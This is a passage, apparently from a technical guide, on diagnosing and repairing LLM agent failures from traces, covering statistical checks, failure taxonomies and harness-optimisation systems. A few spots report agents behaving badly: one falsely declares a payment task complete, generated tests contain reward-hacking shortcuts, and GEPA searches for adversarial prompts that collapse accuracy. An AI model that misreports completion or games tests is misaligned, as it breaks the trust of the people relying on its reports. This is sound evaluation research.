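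Demanding a rerun is therefore reasonable for a published claim about why agents fail, but excessive for every diagnosis in a weekly review. A practical compromise is to rerun a random sample of the diagnoses to measure how often the reader is right, and to rerun any diagnosis that would lead to an expensive change.

### How useful an imperfect location is

Zhang and colleagues point out that a developer often needs only the right stretch of the log, not the exact step. When they accepted any answer within five steps of the label, the all-at-once method's accuracy on the long logs rose to 43%, but a random guess in a log of 40 steps would land that close about 26% of the time. Knowing which agent caused the failure also narrows the search, since a person could begin with that agent's steps. Opus 5 named the right agent in 23 of 28 long logs.

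Whether this saves any time depends on how quickly a person can reject a wrong answer. If reading a whole trace takes $R$ minutes, checking a suggested step takes $c$ minutes, and the suggestion is right with probability $p$, then the expected time with the suggestion is

$$c + (1-p)R$$

which is less than $R$ whenever $p > c/R$. Barke and colleagues' annotators needed about 22 minutes per trace. If a check takes four minutes (an invented figure), the suggestion has to be right more than 18% of the time. The 14.2% of 2025 would have wasted people's time, while the 39% that Opus 4.8 reached on long logs would cut the average from 22 minutes to about 17.

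The calculation holds only if people notice when the suggestion is wrong. A tired engineer may accept a plausible but mistaken step and stop looking, and none of these studies measured how people work with the suggestions. Attaching evidence, such as the rule the step violated or the tool response it conflicts with, should make a wrong suggestion easier to spot. Errors about single runs may matter less when the reviewer counts causes over many runs, because all three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified the agent most often at fault in the long logs.

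## Establishing that a failure recurs

A correct diagnosis of one failed run may not explain any other failure. Before calling the fault a pattern, the reviewer has to count how often it occurs across many runs, including successful ones, which are easy to forget when the assignment is to explain failures.

### Why the successful runs matter

Suppose the invented travel company's reviewer reads 20 of the 200 failed runs and notices that the agent skipped seat selection in 12 of them. The reviewer might plausibly explain the failures by guessing that airlines drop bookings without a seat. The log contains every call to the seat tool, so a short program can check this explanation against all of the week's runs.

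| | Failed | Succeeded | Total | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped seat selection | 90 | 720 | 810 | 11.1% |
| Offered seat selection | 110 | 1,080 | 1,190 | 9.2% |
| All runs | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 | 10.0% |

The sample exaggerated the problem. The agent skipped the step in 45% of all failures, not 60%, and a random 20 would contain 12 or more such runs about one time in eight. It also skipped the step in 40% of the successes. The two failure rates differ by 1.9 percentage points, and dividing that gap by its standard error shows whether chance could explain it. With $p$ as the overall failure rate and $n_1$ and $n_2$ as the sizes of the two groups,

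$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}} = \frac{0.019}{0.0137} \approx 1.4$$

If skipping the step made no difference, a gap at least this large would still turn up about 17% of the time. The 95% interval for the gap runs from −0.9 to +4.6 points, so skipping the step could still cause failures, about 37 of them at the top of that range. But the data aren't a good reason to make the agent offer seats.

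The fault in the Lisbon run would look very different. Suppose the harness cut off a "held" status in 48 of the failures and in 12 of the successes, where the traveller happened to pay the airline in time. Then 80% of the affected runs failed, compared with 7.8% of the rest, a difference large enough to see without a formula.

A program can count tool calls exactly, but recognising many behaviours requires a language model, and its mistakes distort the table. If a model finds all 60 runs with the cut-off status but also wrongly reports it in 5% of the other 1,940, it will list 157 runs, and the failure rate for that status will appear to be about 35% instead of 80%. The reviewer should therefore have a person check a sample of the labels before relying on the counts.

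### Fixed lists and clusters

An LLM judge can produce counts quickly by labeling every run from a list of failure types. Because the list stays the same, a company can compare one month's counts with the next. MAST, the best-known list, sorts its 14 types into three groups: faulty specification, misalignment between agents, and faulty verification. The types include failing to ask for clarification and stopping too early. MAST's annotators reached an agreement of 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

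A fixed list of failure types can't include one that nobody anticipated. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that work for different people and hold private information, and it describes failure types that MAST lacks. Three of MAST's types, including the loss of conversation history, don't arise in such systems. The boundaries between MAST's types are also partly a matter of choice, since an earlier version, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, had 18 types in four groups.

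As with any other count, the number of times a label appears in failed runs needs to be compared with the number in successful runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents running on three models and counted cases of "incorrect verification", where an agent approves an erroneous output.

| Model | Failed runs with the fault | Successful runs with the fault |
|---|---|---|
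| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

The paper concludes that this fault strongly predicts task failure. The gaps between failed and successful runs are large, but the fault's definition probably accounts for part of them, because a failed run usually has a wrong output to approve. A reviewer that read only GPT-OSS-120B's failures would find the fault in nearly all of them and would not learn that half of the successes had it too.

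Clustering starts from the runs instead of a list. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes how this works in Docent, the research lab's tool. A model first answers a question about each transcript separately, such as whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist, and why. A second step groups the answers by root cause. An older interface offered search and clustering directly, but Transluce's *Search and clustering* now directs users to a coding agent that writes a plan of such steps. Transluce's *Docent Agent* recommends splitting broad clusters repeatedly until each is specific enough to act on.

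Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a service called AgentCore that combines the two approaches. According to AWS's *How it works*, AgentCore analyses each session and then sorts the failures into broad categories (such as hallucinations), subcategories, and clusters that share a root cause. For each cluster, it counts and lists the affected sessions.

Clusters of failures can be too broad or too narrow. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) clustered 961 diagnosed failures by linking pairs with similar causes. Linking alone put 650 of them in one cluster, because a chain of similar pairs can connect failures that have little in common. They then required the members of a cluster to resemble one another, on average, more than any of them resembled an outsider. This increased the number of clusters from 23 to 505 and raised agreement with a model-based check on held-out failures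 from 78.0% to 91.8%. However, 381 of the 505 clusters contained only one failure, so most of the clusters don't show that a failure recurs.

A list of eight broad categories had the opposite problem on the same failures. Its "incomplete" category contained 264 of them, from 163 clusters. These included agents that planned without acting and agents that stopped before saving a file, which need different remedies.

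Clustering also carries over any wrong diagnosis in the summaries it groups. If those summaries cover only failed runs, the size of a cluster, like the 12 out of 20 in the seat example, doesn't show whether the same behavior is also common in successful runs.

### Proposing on a sample and testing on every run

Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues (2026), in *Insights Generator*, describe a system from the company Scale AI that separates the search for hypotheses from the counting. It keeps the runs in a table with one row per run, and its agents analyse the table with Python code, so they see summaries and selected passages without loading every trace into their own context. Given a question and a set of runs, the system works as follows:

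1. A program summarises every column of the table, including its gaps, its distribution and any notable correlations, and gives the summary to every agent. The lists of hypotheses $H$ and findings $F$ start empty.
2. An agent called the orchestrator looks at the summary and both lists, then decides whether to send out scouts, send out investigators or finish.
3. Each scout explores a sample of typically 50 to 200 runs and proposes hypotheses, with quotations and an estimate of how common each one is. Scouts are meant to cover a lot of ground, and they leave the proof to others. Their proposals go into $H$.
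4. The orchestrator picks the most promising hypotheses and gives one to each investigator. The investigator turns the suspected behaviour into a question, which a cheaper model answers for each run. The answers form a new column, and the investigator uses it to compare groups, such as failed and successful runs.
5. The investigator reports the hypothesis as confirmed, refuted or inconclusive, and only confirmed ones enter the list of findings: $F \leftarrow F \cup \{f \in F_{\text{new}} : f \text{ is confirmed}\}$. The new column stays in the table for other agents to use, and the process returns to step 2.
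6. When the orchestrator sees no credible lead left, it writes a report from $F$. Each finding states how common the behaviour is, cites runs and usually suggests a fix.

An investigator must also save a list of the runs it is confident show the pattern, or the system rejects its submission. Under its instructions, it may test a large representative subset instead of every run, but should not generalise from a comparison of fewer than 20 runs.

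Among 250 attempts at Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level academic questions, 112 incorrect runs used Python. In 94 of those, the code ran without an error but implemented the wrong mathematical model. Manglik and colleagues reproduced the 112 from the recorded labels, but they couldn't check the 94 that way because it depends on a semantic judgment. The system uses Claude Haiku 4.5 to make such judgments about individual runs. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study, that model was too generous when it judged agents' claims. Its task here is different, but its counts are worth checking by hand in the same way.

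All 951 cited runs on the exam and on SpreadsheetBench, a set of spreadsheet tasks, existed. However, only 41% of the quotations on the exam and 62% on SpreadsheetBench matched the run word for word. The rest may be paraphrases, but presenting them as quotations makes the reviewer's evidence harder to check.

### Tests with engineers

The main test was whether the reports helped people improve an agent. Manglik and colleagues randomly gave professional engineers a report from either Insights Generator or Claude Code with subagents, which also divided the work between scouts and investigators but had no shared table. The engineers didn't know which system had written their report. They had 1.5 hours to improve the harness for SpreadsheetBench, or two hours for APEX-Agents, a set of long tasks in law, banking and consulting. The scores are averages on held-out tasks.

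| Benchmark | Engineers per group | Unmodified harness | Rival report | Insights Generator report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 6 | 27.0% | 43.2% | 57.4% |
| APEX-Agents | 8 | 19.4% | 18.4% | 20.5% |

The 14.2-point gap between the two groups on SpreadsheetBench was statistically significant ($p = 0.016$), and it remained so when Manglik and colleagues left out any one engineer. Each group had six people, so the size of the gap is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 3.6 to 24.8 points. Everyone in a group also received the same report, so another pair of reports from the same two systems might have given a different result.

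The more widely quoted gain of 30.4 points over the unmodified harness is harder to interpret. The paper gives conflicting accounts of which model produced the 27.0% baseline. A note to the results says the study used GPT-5.2, while the protocol says the engineers' versions ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The protocol also gives a reference pass rate of 44% for the unmodified harness on 50 development tasks. If the true baseline was near 44%, the engineers with the rival report gained nothing and those with the Insights Generator report gained about 13 points. The study also had no group of engineers with the traces but no report, so it can't show how much of either group's gain came from a report.

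On APEX-Agents, the two groups differ by only three tasks out of 144 ($p = 0.053$). Engineers with an Insights Generator report averaged 29.5 tasks. The unmodified harness scored 28 in a single baseline evaluation but averaged 30.8 over five evaluations in a related experiment, so any improvement over it is well within noise.

Manglik and colleagues also had 12 experts rate all 23 findings from one report by each system, without telling them which system produced each finding. The averages were 4.25 and 4.22 out of 5, a difference too small to be meaningful at this sample size. Agreement between the experts was 0.10, barely above chance. If a company asked one engineer whether a finding looks right, the answer would depend more on which engineer it asked than on the finding.

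### Tests with a coding agent

In another experiment, a coding agent took the engineers' place. In each round it changed the harness, the changed agent produced new traces, and the analysis system wrote a new report from them. The loop stopped when the score on a set of validation tasks stopped improving. The SpreadsheetBench figures below are pass rates on held-out tasks for the version that did best in validation. For APEX-Agents, the table gives the number of tasks solved out of 144, both for the version that did best in validation and for the one that did best on the held-out tasks.

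| What the coding agent received | SpreadsheetBench, trial 1 | SpreadsheetBench, trial 2 | APEX-Agents, best in validation | APEX-Agents, best on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insights Generator report | 80% | 87.9% | 28 | 42 |
| Rival report (Claude Code with subagents) | 76% | 81.8% | 23 | 32 |
| Report from a recursive language model | 79% | 81.8% | 30 | 32 |
| Traces without a report | – | 82.8% | 39 | 39 |
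| Harness code only | 80% | 75.8% | 35 | 35 |
| Unmodified harness | 41–44% | – | 30.8 | 30.8 |

Most of the gain on SpreadsheetBench did not require analyzing failures. A coding agent that saw only the harness code reached 80% in the first trial, the same score as an agent given the Insights Generator report. The agent with the report did better in the second trial, but its five-point lead over an agent given the plain traces comes from one trial on about 100 tasks and could easily be noise.

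The 42 tasks solved on APEX-Agents come from a column that Manglik and colleagues call an upper bound. It reports the best of seven rounds for the Insights Generator and the best of two to four for the others, with each best round chosen by the same scores the column reports. The version a company would have chosen, based on validation, solved 28 tasks, fewer than the unmodified harness solved on average. The difference between the 42 and the baseline is also no longer significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. These results don't show that a report helps a coding agent more than the traces it came from.

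Working without evidence about the runs carried a risk. In the first SpreadsheetBench trial, the agent that saw only the code raised the score to 80% in its first round, then told the reviewed agent to write its best estimate instead of leaving a cell empty. Some cells were supposed to be empty, and the score fell to 58%. The Insights Generator's loop also added a harmful step on APEX-Agents, a planning step that made the reviewed agent produce plans instead of answers. The coding agent removed it after the problem appeared in the next report.

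### What testing every run costs

With Claude Opus 4.6, a report cost about $17 for 296 SpreadsheetBench runs, $71 for the 250 exam runs and $174 for 236 of the much longer APEX-Agents runs. With the open model GLM-5.3 Flash, the costs were $8, $18 and $19. LLM judges consistently preferred GLM's reports. In single patching trials, GLM did about as well as the uncapped version with Opus on SpreadsheetBench but solved fewer APEX-Agents tasks (34 against 42, each in its best round).

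Limiting the budget had a less visible effect. With Opus and a cap of $10 or $25 per APEX-Agents report, the money ran out before the orchestrator sent out any investigators, so the reports consisted of untested hypotheses. At the $10 cap, about 18% of the cited run numbers didn't exist. Downstream scores were 33 or 34 tasks under every cap, too close to the unmodified harness's score to distinguish. A company with a small budget would do better to test two or three hypotheses properly than to collect a long list of untested ones.

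There is little direct evidence for dividing the work between scouts and investigators. When Manglik and colleagues replaced both with general-purpose subagents, the best patching score fell from 34 to 31 tasks on APEX-Agents, which is within noise, and from 87.9% to 83.8% in a single SpreadsheetBench trial. The LLM judges favoured the full system more clearly. Across SpreadsheetBench and the exam, it won 76.0% of its comparisons with other systems' reports, while the version with general-purpose subagents won 65.6%. But in 13 of 16 comparisons in a separate test, the judges preferred a report containing unsupported findings to the same report with those findings removed. They seem to favour reports with more findings, so their preferences shouldn't decide which design is best. The patching score clearly fell only when the researchers removed the tool that questions a model about every run,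 which left 19 tasks solved.

### Difficult tasks can make a behaviour look harmful

A reviewer can misinterpret even a large, statistically solid difference. Suppose the travel company's reviewer finds that, in one week, runs with more than three flight searches fail 19.2% of the time and the others 7.9%, so it might recommend a limit on searches. But 300 of that week's requests are for trips with several legs, which are harder to book and also take more searching, so the difficulty of those trips may explain the difference.

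| Failed runs | More than three searches | Three or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Several legs | 60 of 200 (30%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| One leg | 11 of 170 (6.5%) | 99 of 1,530 (6.5%) |
| All trips | 71 of 370 (19.2%) | 129 of 1,630 (7.9%) |

Within each kind of trip, the number of searches makes no difference to how often the agent fails. The difficulty of the trip is a confounder because it affects both the number of searches and the failure rate. A limit on searches would only have hampered the agent on the trips that need them.

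This mistake would be easy to make with Manglik and colleagues' data. In their SpreadsheetBench runs, the agent passed about 27% of tasks on individual cells and 76% of tasks on whole sheets, so any habit specific to cell tasks will look harmful. Of the 21 APEX-Agents runs without a tool call, 20 were on law tasks. Comparing runs with and without tool calls would therefore largely measure how law tasks differ from the rest.

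A blog post by Manglik, Chatrath and Xue (2026), also titled *Insights Generator*, includes a finding that shows how hard it can be to isolate a cause. In 17 SpreadsheetBench runs, the agent turned on a recalculation setting to fix a problem with Excel, and all 17 failed. The post calls the habit a superstition inherited from training data. If 58% of all runs fail, as in the data above, 17 random runs would all fail about once in 11,000 tries. But if the 17 were all cell tasks, that would happen about once in 210 tries, which is weaker evidence when a system looks at many possible patterns. The agent also turned on the setting because something had already gone wrong, so these runs were more likely to fail whatever it did next. The setting may well be useless, but trying it on a spreadsheet would be a more direct way to establish that.

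The best protection is to compare runs of the same task. When one model does worse than another, Transluce suggests using Docent to find the tasks where the score dropped, compare a failed run with successful runs on the same task, and check whether avoiding the suspected fault helped the successful runs. The Insights Generator couldn't make this comparison on the SpreadsheetBench and exam data, which contain only one run per task. Live requests rarely repeat exactly, but the travel company can at least compare trips with the same number of legs, travellers and airlines. The reviewer should also check that the suspected behaviour came before the first sign of trouble.

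### Testing many ideas at once

A reviewer that can test a hypothesis in minutes will test a lot of them, and some will pass by luck. With a 5% threshold, the chance that at least one of 40 independent false hypotheses passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{40} \approx 87\%$$

A simple correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so 0.05 becomes 0.00125 for 40 tests. The finding about the cut-off status line would easily meet that threshold. The correction works only if the reviewer counts everything it tried, including subgroups and alternative definitions that produced no findings. The published instructions for the Insights Generator's investigators include repeating comparisons on different samples, but not adjusting for the number of hypotheses.

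When a scout samples up to 200 of 250 runs, the investigator also ends up testing the hypothesis partly on the runs that suggested it. In the seat example, the 12 suspicious runs are among the 90 failures without seat selection. Excluding them leaves 78 of 180 failures without seat selection, or 43%, which is even closer to the 40% among the successes. The travel company could avoid the overlap by looking for hypotheses in one week's runs and testing them on the next week's, provided the harness hasn't changed in between.

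Rare, serious faults need a different standard. If the agent charged three travellers twice, the reviewer doesn't need a significance test, because each double charge in the payment records is already a fault. The reviewer does need statistics to claim that something harmless in itself, like skipping seat selection, leads to failures. The Insights Generator's orchestrator has a similar instruction not to drop a hypothesis just because it applies to few runs.

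### Searching for a step that never happened

Many faults are omissions, and a text search can't find what isn't in the log. Manglik and colleagues therefore instruct scouts to search for what an agent would have written if it had performed the missing step, then compare the runs with and without a match.

The travel company's reviewer might suspect that the agent should check a booking's status before announcing success. It would search for calls to the status tool, or for phrases such as "the booking is ticketed", and list the runs that announced a booking without either. It should compare only runs in which the check was due. A run that found no suitable flight has no booking to check, so counting it as an omission would make the fault look more common than it is and probably change its apparent effect.

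No match can also mean that the agent performed the step in another way or that the harness didn't log it, so the reviewer should read a few of the runs without a match before counting them all as omissions. If no run includes the step, the reviewer has no runs to compare and has to get the idea from outside the logs, such as from the airline's documentation or company policy. Manglik, Chatrath and Xue give an example close to this from AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps. In 96% of failed runs, the agent's final check was whether a call to an app had succeeded, not whether the task was complete. This is a promising lead, but without the same figure for successful runs, we can't tell whether it explains the failures.

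### Writing new tests for the suspected cause

All these methods are limited to runs that have already happened. Huang and colleagues' ProbeAgent creates new tasks to test whether the same agent repeats a mistake. It starts with a failed run and has a language model explain what the agent did wrong or left out, at what point, under what condition, and what it should have done. It then builds "sibling" tasks that keep the suspected condition but change the subject, data, tools or output format. If an agent analysed a CSV file and stopped without saving its report, a sibling task might require it to query a database and save the result as JSON.

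The same agent attempts each sibling, normally three times, and an LLM judge decides whether the original error recurred. A sibling counts once however many of its attempts show the error. If $m$ siblings were tested and the error recurred in $\rho$ of them, the verdict is

$$v = \begin{cases} \text{agent behaviour} & \text{if } m \ge 3 \text{ and } \rho/m \ge 2/3 \\ \text{weak} & \text{if } m \ge 3 \text{ and } 0 < \rho/m < 2/3 \\ \text{task-specific} & \text{if } m \ge 3 \text{ and } \rho = 0 \\ \text{unverified} & \text{if } m < 3 \end{cases}$$

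Huang and colleagues had 239 explanations, of which 119 reached this stage within the budget.

| Verdict | Explanations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agent behaviour | 20 | 16.8% |
| Weak | 26 | 21.8% |
| Task-specific | 48 | 40.3% |
| Unverified | 25 | 21.0% |

Of the 94 explanations with enough siblings, about half never recurred and only a fifth met the standard for agent behaviour. A convincing account of one run is therefore not enough to establish a general weakness of the agent.

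The labels are uncertain because they rest on only three siblings. If an agent makes a particular error in 20% of attempts whenever the condition holds, three attempts at each sibling would lead to a verdict of "agent behaviour" about 48% of the time, "weak" 38% and "task-specific" 13%. ProbeAgent also doesn't build matching tasks without the suspected condition. If an agent often forgets to save its work, the error will recur in the siblings whether or not the condition contributes to it.

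Generated tests can be faulty. Over 1,451 rounds of building, ProbeAgent rejected 349 candidates because the reference solution failed or because doing nothing was enough to pass. A separate reviewing agent then rejected 638 that had passed those checks. The problem it reported most often, in 565 rounds, was a shortcut that earned a pass without the intended work. Even after this, a manual check of 20 environments found a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous format requirement in six.

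For the invented Lisbon failure, the travel company could write three sibling scenarios in a simulated environment, for a hotel, a train and a hire car. Each would have a long booking response that ends in the status "held". The company could then write three more with the same status in a short response. If the agent announces a confirmed booking in both sets, it trusts reservation codes too readily. If it does so only after the long responses, the harness's 1,000-character limit is the more likely cause.

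## Turning a diagnosis into a recommended change

Once the reviewer suspects the harness's 1,000-character limit in the invented Lisbon run, it has to decide what change to recommend. It could recommend a higher limit, a booking tool that puts the status first, a database check before the agent can finish, or an instruction to look up every booking again. Any of these might have prevented the failure in the Lisbon run, but they differ in the resources they require and in what else they affect.

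### What can be changed

| What changes | When it suits | Cost | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The agent has the information and tools it needs but follows a poor procedure | Minutes to write, plus extra text in every run | Tasks that already worked, since every run reads the same text |
| Tool descriptions | The agent picks the wrong tool or fills in a field wrongly | Minutes to write | The agent's choice between this tool and similar ones |
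| Tool code | A tool hides errors, buries important facts or accepts bad values | Programming and tests | Other programs that use the tool |
| Control flow | The agent loops, stops early or finishes without a check | Programming and a lot of testing | Almost any run, for example by trapping the agent in repeated checks |
| Memory or stored skills | Many tasks need the same know-how | Regular upkeep | Other models that load the same advice, and tasks it no longer fits |
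| The model's training | A bad tendency persists whatever the harness does | Access to the model's weights, training data, computing time and broad retesting | Abilities that nobody thought to measure |

Developers spend much of their time repairing parts of an agent other than its instructions, though instructions are the most tempting to change because they take so little effort. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents*, collected about 57,780 issues, commits and other development records from 30 open-source agents. About 45% of the records concerned the harness. The researchers divided the harness into seven layers and found flaws in all of them: the execution environment, the tool interface, context and memory, lifecycle (loops, retries and stopping rules), observability (logging), verification, and governance (permissions and approvals).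 Flaws were most common in tools, lifecycle and observability, where 29 of the 30 agents had them.

### Why a trace does not point to a line of code

The harness assembles the text a model receives from templates, memory and tool output. An agent's trace contains that text but may not show what produced it. The Lisbon trace, for example, contains the shortened response but doesn't name the function that shortened it or the file that sets the limit.

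Chen and colleagues built a system called HarnessFix to make that connection. In one of their examples, an agent had to send a payment request in a simulated app. It read the documentation, which said that the recipient's email address was required, and then left the address out. The request failed, but the harness swallowed the error and recorded a success. The agent declared the task complete, although no payment request existed. HarnessFix handles such a run as follows:

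1. It divides the trace into steps and labels each with its role, its status and any visible effect on the outside world. The failed request gets the labels "success" and "no observable effect".
2. It links the steps. One link runs from the documentation to the incomplete request, and another from the false success to the decision to finish.
3. It ties each step and link to an "implementation anchor", which is the file, prompt template or tool definition that produced or governed it.
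4. It works backwards from the failure to the responsible steps, then names the cause and the harness layers involved. It merges diagnoses from different runs if they share a cause.
5. It picks from a fixed list of repair types for those layers and writes a repair specification, which lists the files that may change, the files that may not, and how the harness must behave afterwards.
6. It writes a patch to that specification and tests it.

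For the payment request, the specification required the harness to show API errors to the agent and to accept "task complete" only with evidence that the app's state had changed. It put the task data, the test labels and the public interfaces off limits. It did not mention email addresses. Seeing the error gives the agent a chance to correct this mistake and others like it, which a rule about email addresses would not have done.

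Three annotators labelled 80 failed runs to measure the diagnoses. Given only the raw trace, the system named the right step in 55% of the runs, the right place in the harness in 50% and the right type of repair in 51%. With the links and anchors, those figures rose to 85%, 81% and 83%. These results aren't comparable with the Who&When scores, because the runs are different and HarnessFix could also read the harness's code. The annotators also used HarnessFix's list of repair types, which probably made agreement easier.

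HarnessFix's repairs raised GPT-5 mini's success rate by 6.3 to 18.4 percentage points on held-out tasks from four benchmarks. When HarnessFix could change only prompts, the gains fell to between 0.7 and 7.3 points. The harness repaired for GPT-5 mini on GAIA, a set of research questions, also raised the success rates of four other models by 5.5 to 9.5 points, compared with 14.5 to 17.7 when HarnessFix repaired the harness for each model separately. Some repairs therefore help other models, but a company that switches models should expect to review the harness again.

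### Searching with every earlier attempt on file

HarnessFix narrows the choice of edit before it writes any code. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) leaves that choice to a coding agent and gives it far more to read.

1. The search starts from a few working harnesses. A program runs each on a set of search tasks and saves its code, scores and traces in a folder.
2. The coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, looks through the folders with ordinary search commands, forms a theory about what went wrong and writes one or more new harnesses.
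3. The program checks that each new harness has the right interface, runs it on the search tasks and saves the results in the same way.
4. After about 20 rounds and 60 harnesses, the search returns those that no other harness beats on every goal at once, such as accuracy and the amount of text the model has to read.

The agent outputs a complete program, usually of 100 to 1,000 lines. A single evaluation can produce up to ten million tokens of records, far more than the agent can read at once, so it has to choose which files to read. In one search it read a median of 82 files per round, split about equally between earlier code and traces.

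The traces seem to matter a lot. On text-classification tasks, the median harness scored 34.6% when the agent could see only code and scores, 34.9% when it also had written summaries, and 50.0% when it had the traces. In the Insights Generator's patching loop, by contrast, an agent with only the harness code sometimes did as well as the others. The tasks differ, and neither result shows how much a report or a trace helps in general.

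The final gains are uneven. The chosen classification harness scored 48.6% on test data, against 40.9% for ACE, the best hand-designed rival, but about 70% of that lead came from one dataset on criminal charges. On a chemistry dataset, it did slightly worse than ACE. In olympiad mathematics, a harness that looks up similar solved problems scored 4.7 points higher than using no lookup, but only 1.3 points higher than a standard keyword search. On TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the final harness scored 76.4%, against 74.7% for the one the search started from. Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks for the search and the final score, so that comparison doesn't show how the harness would do on new tasks.

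The log of the TerminalBench-2 search is more useful to a reviewer than the score. In each of the first two rounds, the coding agent paired a plausible bug fix with a new prompt that encouraged the reviewed agent to clean up after itself. The success rate fell from 64.4% to 58.9% and 57.8%. In the third round, the coding agent noticed that both versions used the new prompt, so it restored the old one and kept the fixes, and the rate rose to 63.3%. It concluded that the cleanup instructions had led the reviewed agent to delete things the task still needed. Three more changes, to the completion rules, the prompt and the waiting time, also lowered the score. In round seven, the coding agent kept the existing logic and added a snapshot of the computer's files and installed software to the first prompt, which produced the best harness so far.

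The first two rounds show why a recommendation should contain only one change. If a fix and a new instruction are introduced together and the score falls, nobody can tell which caused the drop. But the coding agent may have read too much into some of these scores. The 1.1-point drop in round three equals about one more failed attempt in 90, which could easily be chance.

A higher score also doesn't show what kind of improvement the agent has made. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reran Meta-Harness and gave each agent many attempts at every task. It compared pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt, with pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts. On the criminal-charges dataset, the optimised harness raised a 20-billion-parameter model's pass@1 by 25.1 points, to 16.1 points above that of a 120-billion-parameter model with the original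 harness. With 64 attempts, the smaller model gained only 3 points from the optimised harness and was 4 points behind the larger model. It had solved 53 of the 100 tasks at least once with the original harness, and with the optimised one it solved 49 of those and seven others. Most of the improvement therefore came from succeeding more often at tasks the model could already solve.

A harness can do more in exceptional cases, such as a question that asked who had produced the film *Blow Out*. The original harness repeated the whole question as its second search and never found the right article in 128 attempts. The optimised harness searched for the name it had just found, retrieved the article 125 times and answered correctly 122 times. A reviewer can check whether the agent ever succeeds at similar tasks. If it does, better instructions may help it succeed more often. If it doesn't, the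 reviewer should first ask what information or tool is missing.

The search can also end without an improvement. *HERO* (2026), a paper on prompt optimisation that uses Meta-Harness for comparison, keeps the original harness when no candidate beats it. A reviewer also needs to be able to recommend no change, or it will eventually recommend a useless one.

### Merging lessons from single runs into a skill

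A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. *Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded runs to improve these folders.

1. An agent attempts a set of tasks with the current skill, and a program marks each run as a success or a failure.
2. An analyst reads each run separately and proposes a patch to the skill. For a failure, the analyst can open the files, compare them with the correct answer and try out a fix. If it can't explain the failure, it proposes nothing. For a success, it makes a single pass and looks for habits worth keeping.
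3. A model merges the patches in small groups, then merges the results, until one patch remains. Its instructions are to keep advice that recurs and drop advice that fits only one run.
4. A program applies the final patch and rejects edits to files that don't exist or that conflict with each other.

The same model does every step, so the method doesn't need a stronger teacher. Ni and colleagues tested it on 200 held-out spreadsheet tasks with two sizes of the Qwen3.5 model. In the last row, each model improved the skill using its own runs.

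| Skill | 122-billion-parameter model | 35-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 19.0% |
| Written by people at Anthropic | 48.3% | 9.7% |
| The same skill after Trace2Skill | 69.8% | 29.7% |

The human-written skill helped the larger model but halved the smaller one's score. Because the same advice can help one model and hurt another, a recommendation should name the model whose runs it came from.

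The paper's largest reported gain, 57.65 points on questions about tables, looks impressive because it is measured against a weak draft that a model had written from memory. The larger model scored 23.7% with that draft and 81.4% with the new skill, but it had already scored 74.7% with the human-written skill.

Merging appears to find common procedures. In one set of 323 patches, the four most common procedures each appeared in between 16% and 55% of the patches. They included reading formulas back after writing them and deleting rows in an order that doesn't corrupt the sheet. But advice learned from one kind of task can hurt performance on another. When Ni and colleagues used only patches from the larger model's successful spreadsheet runs, that model's score on table questions fell by 10 points.

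By default, Trace2Skill applies the merged patch without testing its parts. Ni and colleagues also tried adding one patch at a time, each time choosing the one that scored best on 32 validation tasks. The score rose for a few rounds, then stalled below the score from merging all the patches. Many of the later patches repeated advice already in the skill, and others fixed some tasks but broke ones that had worked. A patch's value depended on which others were present. These results favour merging, but a company that merges doesn't know the effect of any single edit and can realistically undo only the whole rewrite.

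### Rewriting prompts from written feedback

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) is older and changes only prompts. It starts with an AI system, a set of training tasks, a scoring function and a limit on the number of runs. The scoring function also returns text where it can, such as a compiler's error message.

1. GEPA picks one of its existing sets of prompts. It considers those that hold the best score on at least one validation task and favours those that lead on many.
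2. It runs the system on a few training tasks and collects the traces and written feedback.
3. A language model reads them, works out what the prompt contributed to each success or failure, and rewrites one prompt.
4. GEPA runs the same few tasks again. If the score improves, the new version joins the collection, and GEPA measures it on all the validation tasks.
5. When the runs are used up, GEPA returns the version with the best average on the validation tasks.

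The selection rule in step 1 keeps a prompt that is unusually good at a few tasks, even if its average score is poor. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, this rule gave an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points from always improving the current best prompt.

GEPA raised the same model's average score across six tasks by 9.6 points. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights according to its scores, raised the average by 3.7 points and used about six times as many runs. But reinforcement learning did better on competition mathematics (38% against 32%), and GEPA gained less than two points on an instruction-following test. An optional step that combines prompts from different versions lowered GEPA's score on that test from 38.6% to 28.2%, below the unmodified system's 36.9%.

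Agrawal and colleagues also reversed GEPA's goal, so that it searched for harmful prompts. It found an instruction that mixed a formatting rule with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. This instruction cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition mathematics from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model began to copy the format's placeholder instead of giving an answer. A reviewer is unlikely to write anything so harmful by accident, but the result shows that irrelevant text in a prompt can substantially lower a model's accuracy.

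GEPA has done less well in later comparisons, although rival teams ran them. In Lee and colleagues' classification search, GEPA's best version scored 40.2%, while sampling new harnesses independently produced one that scored 44.2%. Chen and colleagues started GEPA, Meta-Harness and HarnessFix from the same harnesses, all with GPT-5 mini.

| | GAIA | SWE-Bench Verified | AppWorld | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
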